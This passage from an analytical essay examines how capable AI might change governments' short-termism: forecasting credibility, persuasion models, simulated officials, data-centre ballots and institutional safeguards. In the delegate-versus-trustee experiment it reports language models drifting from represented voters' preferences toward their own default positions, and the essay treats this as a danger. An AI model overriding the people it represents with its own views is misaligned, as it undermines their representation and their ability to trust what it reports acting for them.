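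The forecast would have to be credible, and one from an AI that obeys the official who wants to build the barrier would not settle the doubts about motive that Gailmard and Patty describe. The AI would need to answer to someone else, such as an independent forecasting office, and preferably have a public record of past predictions. Even then, it could build that record most easily on questions that resolve within months, and voters might reasonably trust its forecasts for 2060 less.

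### Persuading voters instead

An incumbent who can change voters' minds cheaply may not need to offer them results. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a leader who needs majority support to enact a policy and can pay to shift public opinion. The leader's preferred policy may change with circumstances, but public opinion stays the same until somebody pays to shift it. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

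Suppose 70% of the public support a policy that the leader also wants this year, but there is an even chance that the leader will want the opposite next year. Suppose also that the cost of moving opinion is the square of the number of percentage points moved. If the leader waits, a reversal will require a 20-point shift costing 400, so the expected cost is 200. If the leader moves opinion by 10 points now, that costs 100, plus another 100 if the reversal comes, for an expected cost of 150. The leader therefore saves money by weakening support for a policy that the leader and most of the public currently support. In the single-leader version of the model, any attempt to shape opinion moves it towards an even split, where it is easiest to tip either way, and opinion gets there sooner when persuasion is cheaper.

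This result is less clear when rival leaders alternate in office. An evenly divided public is as easy for the next leader to sway as for the current one, so each has some reason to build a majority too large for the other to overturn easily. Kunievsky finds that in this case, better persuasion technology can raise or lower polarisation.

The model doesn't include delayed benefits or forgetful voters, so any lesson about short-termism is an extrapolation. It does allow for a well-meaning leader who persuades people to accept a policy that benefits them. If AI made persuasion easier, a government could build support for a carbon tax or a pension fund that its successors would find hard to raid. It could also use persuasion to stay in office after achieving nothing, whereas the existing bias towards visible results at least requires an incumbent to produce some.

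Christiano worries that AI could make it easier to win people over to simple ideas than to complex ones, in which case people with subtler views could not copy the strategy. If so, a promise of "lower bills by spring" would gain more from AI than the case for a sinking fund. Kunievsky's model assumes that opinion is equally hard to move in either direction, so it cannot represent this difference.

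### AI as a delegate or a trustee

Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who does what constituents want, from a trustee, who acts on a judgment of their interests. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in both roles. They used GPT-4o to write profiles of 100 fictional American voters. As delegates, four models predicted how each person would vote on a set of policies. As trustees, the models estimated how well off a "yes" or a "no" would leave that person, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote. In one version the estimates covered six five-year periods:

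total = u₁ + αu₂ + α²u₃ + α³u₄ + α⁴u₅ + α⁵u₆

Here u₁ is the person's estimated welfare in the first five years, u₆ is their estimated welfare in years 25 to 30, and α sets how much the future counts. The formula resembles Nordhaus's forgetting factor, except that it weights future periods instead of past ones. Every period has the same weight when α is 1, but when α is 0.5 the last five years count only 1/32 as much as the first five.

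When the researchers gave the long term more weight, the votes moved towards expert opinion on most issues where experts largely agree. Average support for restricting carbon emissions was 75% when the models acted as delegates and almost 100% when they acted as trustees. On contested issues, the votes moved towards each model's default, the answer it gave when it wasn't representing a voter. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% as a trustee, while GPT-4o's matched 63% and 83% of the time. The change was greatest for Republican profiles, whose agreement with the defaults on contested issues rose from 19% to nearly 62%.

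The experiment is stronger evidence of a danger than of a benefit. Every model's default position already matched the experts' on issues where experts agree, so the apparent gain in foresight might be the same drift towards the model's own opinion. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether they felt well represented. The models are from earlier generations than the best systems of late 2026, though the two larger ones showed bigger gaps between the roles than the two smaller ones.

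A government using such a system would also have to choose α. An incumbent in a close race would have a reason to set it low, and one who set it high could expect opponents to say that a machine was overruling the public.

### Simulated officials and real ballots

Other researchers have used language models to play the politicians. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI predicts the fate and effects of AI policies. An appendix describes an earlier system in which simulated officials and interest groups weighed re-election, party, the economy, national security and AI safety. Safety usually did not have the largest weight. The system correctly predicted 77% of 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, including 95% of the clear cases and 66% of the hard ones. Measures tended to pass when the public was already worried about a problem and the cost to industry was low.

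The researchers also changed the facts of some cases. A bill to license the most advanced AI had failed because of a veto, but its predicted chance of adoption was 82% when they set it one week after a catastrophic AI attack. A ban on election deepfakes had passed, but its predicted chance fell to 30% when the public was unaware of the problem and compliance was expensive. These results resemble the American pattern of passing financial laws after crashes.

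None of this shows that real officials want to be re-elected, because the researchers wrote that motive into the simulation. The language models may also have memorized some of the real decisions. Le and colleagues include the system as background and don't present its results as current findings. Their main benchmark, which covers a larger set of policies, is another reason for caution. A forecast based only on where a bill came from scored 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model given information about the bill itself scored 0.80, and reached 0.89 only when it was also given information about earlier events.

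The earlier system ranked policies by multiplying each one's chance of adoption by its expected effectiveness, and this method is more relevant to a government with an AI adviser. Suppose a licence for advanced AI would be 90% effective but has a 20% chance of passing, while a disclosure rule would be 30% effective with a 90% chance. The licence scores 0.18 and the rule 0.27, so the adviser recommends the rule. That is sensible advice for someone with limited time in office, but it means the electoral constraint shapes the recommendation even though the AI isn't trying to win votes.

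Elections already affect the supply of AI. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

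The results fit the idea that voters respond to costs they can see, since a data centre is conspicuous and much of its benefit goes elsewhere. They are poor evidence that voters are impatient, because someone who votes to protect the town's water supply may be thinking further ahead than the company that wants to use it. The votes were also on the projects themselves, so they don't show whether residents would punish a mayor who approved one. Towns that put data centres on the ballot may also be unusually hostile to them. Still, the results show that a national government that wants more computing power, even for long-term planning, may need local voters to accept the data centres.

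### Which institutions would still work

Some existing safeguards would work no matter how fast a government could act, while others depend on officials who take time or can refuse. The entries in the table are inferred from how the institutions operate today, because none has yet faced a government with very capable AI.

| Institution | What should carry over | What depends on people or time |
|---|---|---|
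| Automatic pension increases | A fixed date and formula | Parliament must notice and correct a faulty formula |
| Independent central bank | Long terms and votes by a committee | Members must be willing to refuse the government |
| Fiscal rule | A cap on total borrowing | Auditors must find spending that a government has hidden |
| Pre-election forecast | A publication date set by law | Departments must give the forecasters honest figures |
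| Commissioner's right to delay a bill | A legal pause before the vote | The pause assumes that a review takes weeks |

The formula for American pensions is probably the most durable of these, because nobody chooses when benefits rise. Canada's pension plan should also hold up fairly well, because ministers would still have to agree before changing the contribution rate, even if each provincial government had its own AI adviser.

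Central banks are more exposed. Nixon had to pressure Burns for months, and other members of the Fed's committee still dissented. Kulveit and colleagues regard this kind of human discretion as one of the main things that keep states responsive to their citizens. An obedient AI would not dissent from whoever directs it. If a central bank used AI for analysis and its members still set interest rates, the bank could remain independent. If the finance ministry instructed the AI that set the rates, the bank might still be independent in law, but no official there could refuse the ministry's instructions.

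Capable AI would help governments evade fiscal rules and help auditors catch them. Governments could use it to find many more ways around the rules, like the town-owned companies that some Italian mayors used. Auditors could use it to check every municipality in Brazil instead of a random sample. Governments may benefit before auditors do, because gains in administration can arrive faster than the safeguards around them, as in the model in Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026).

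AI might weaken the case for letting a commissioner like Israel's delay a bill to prepare an opinion, because a parliament in a hurry would point out that an AI could write one in an hour. But delay also gives opponents time to organise, journalists time to find out who would pay, and voters time to decide whether they object. A legal minimum period between publishing a bill and voting on it would protect that time, however quickly an opinion could be written.
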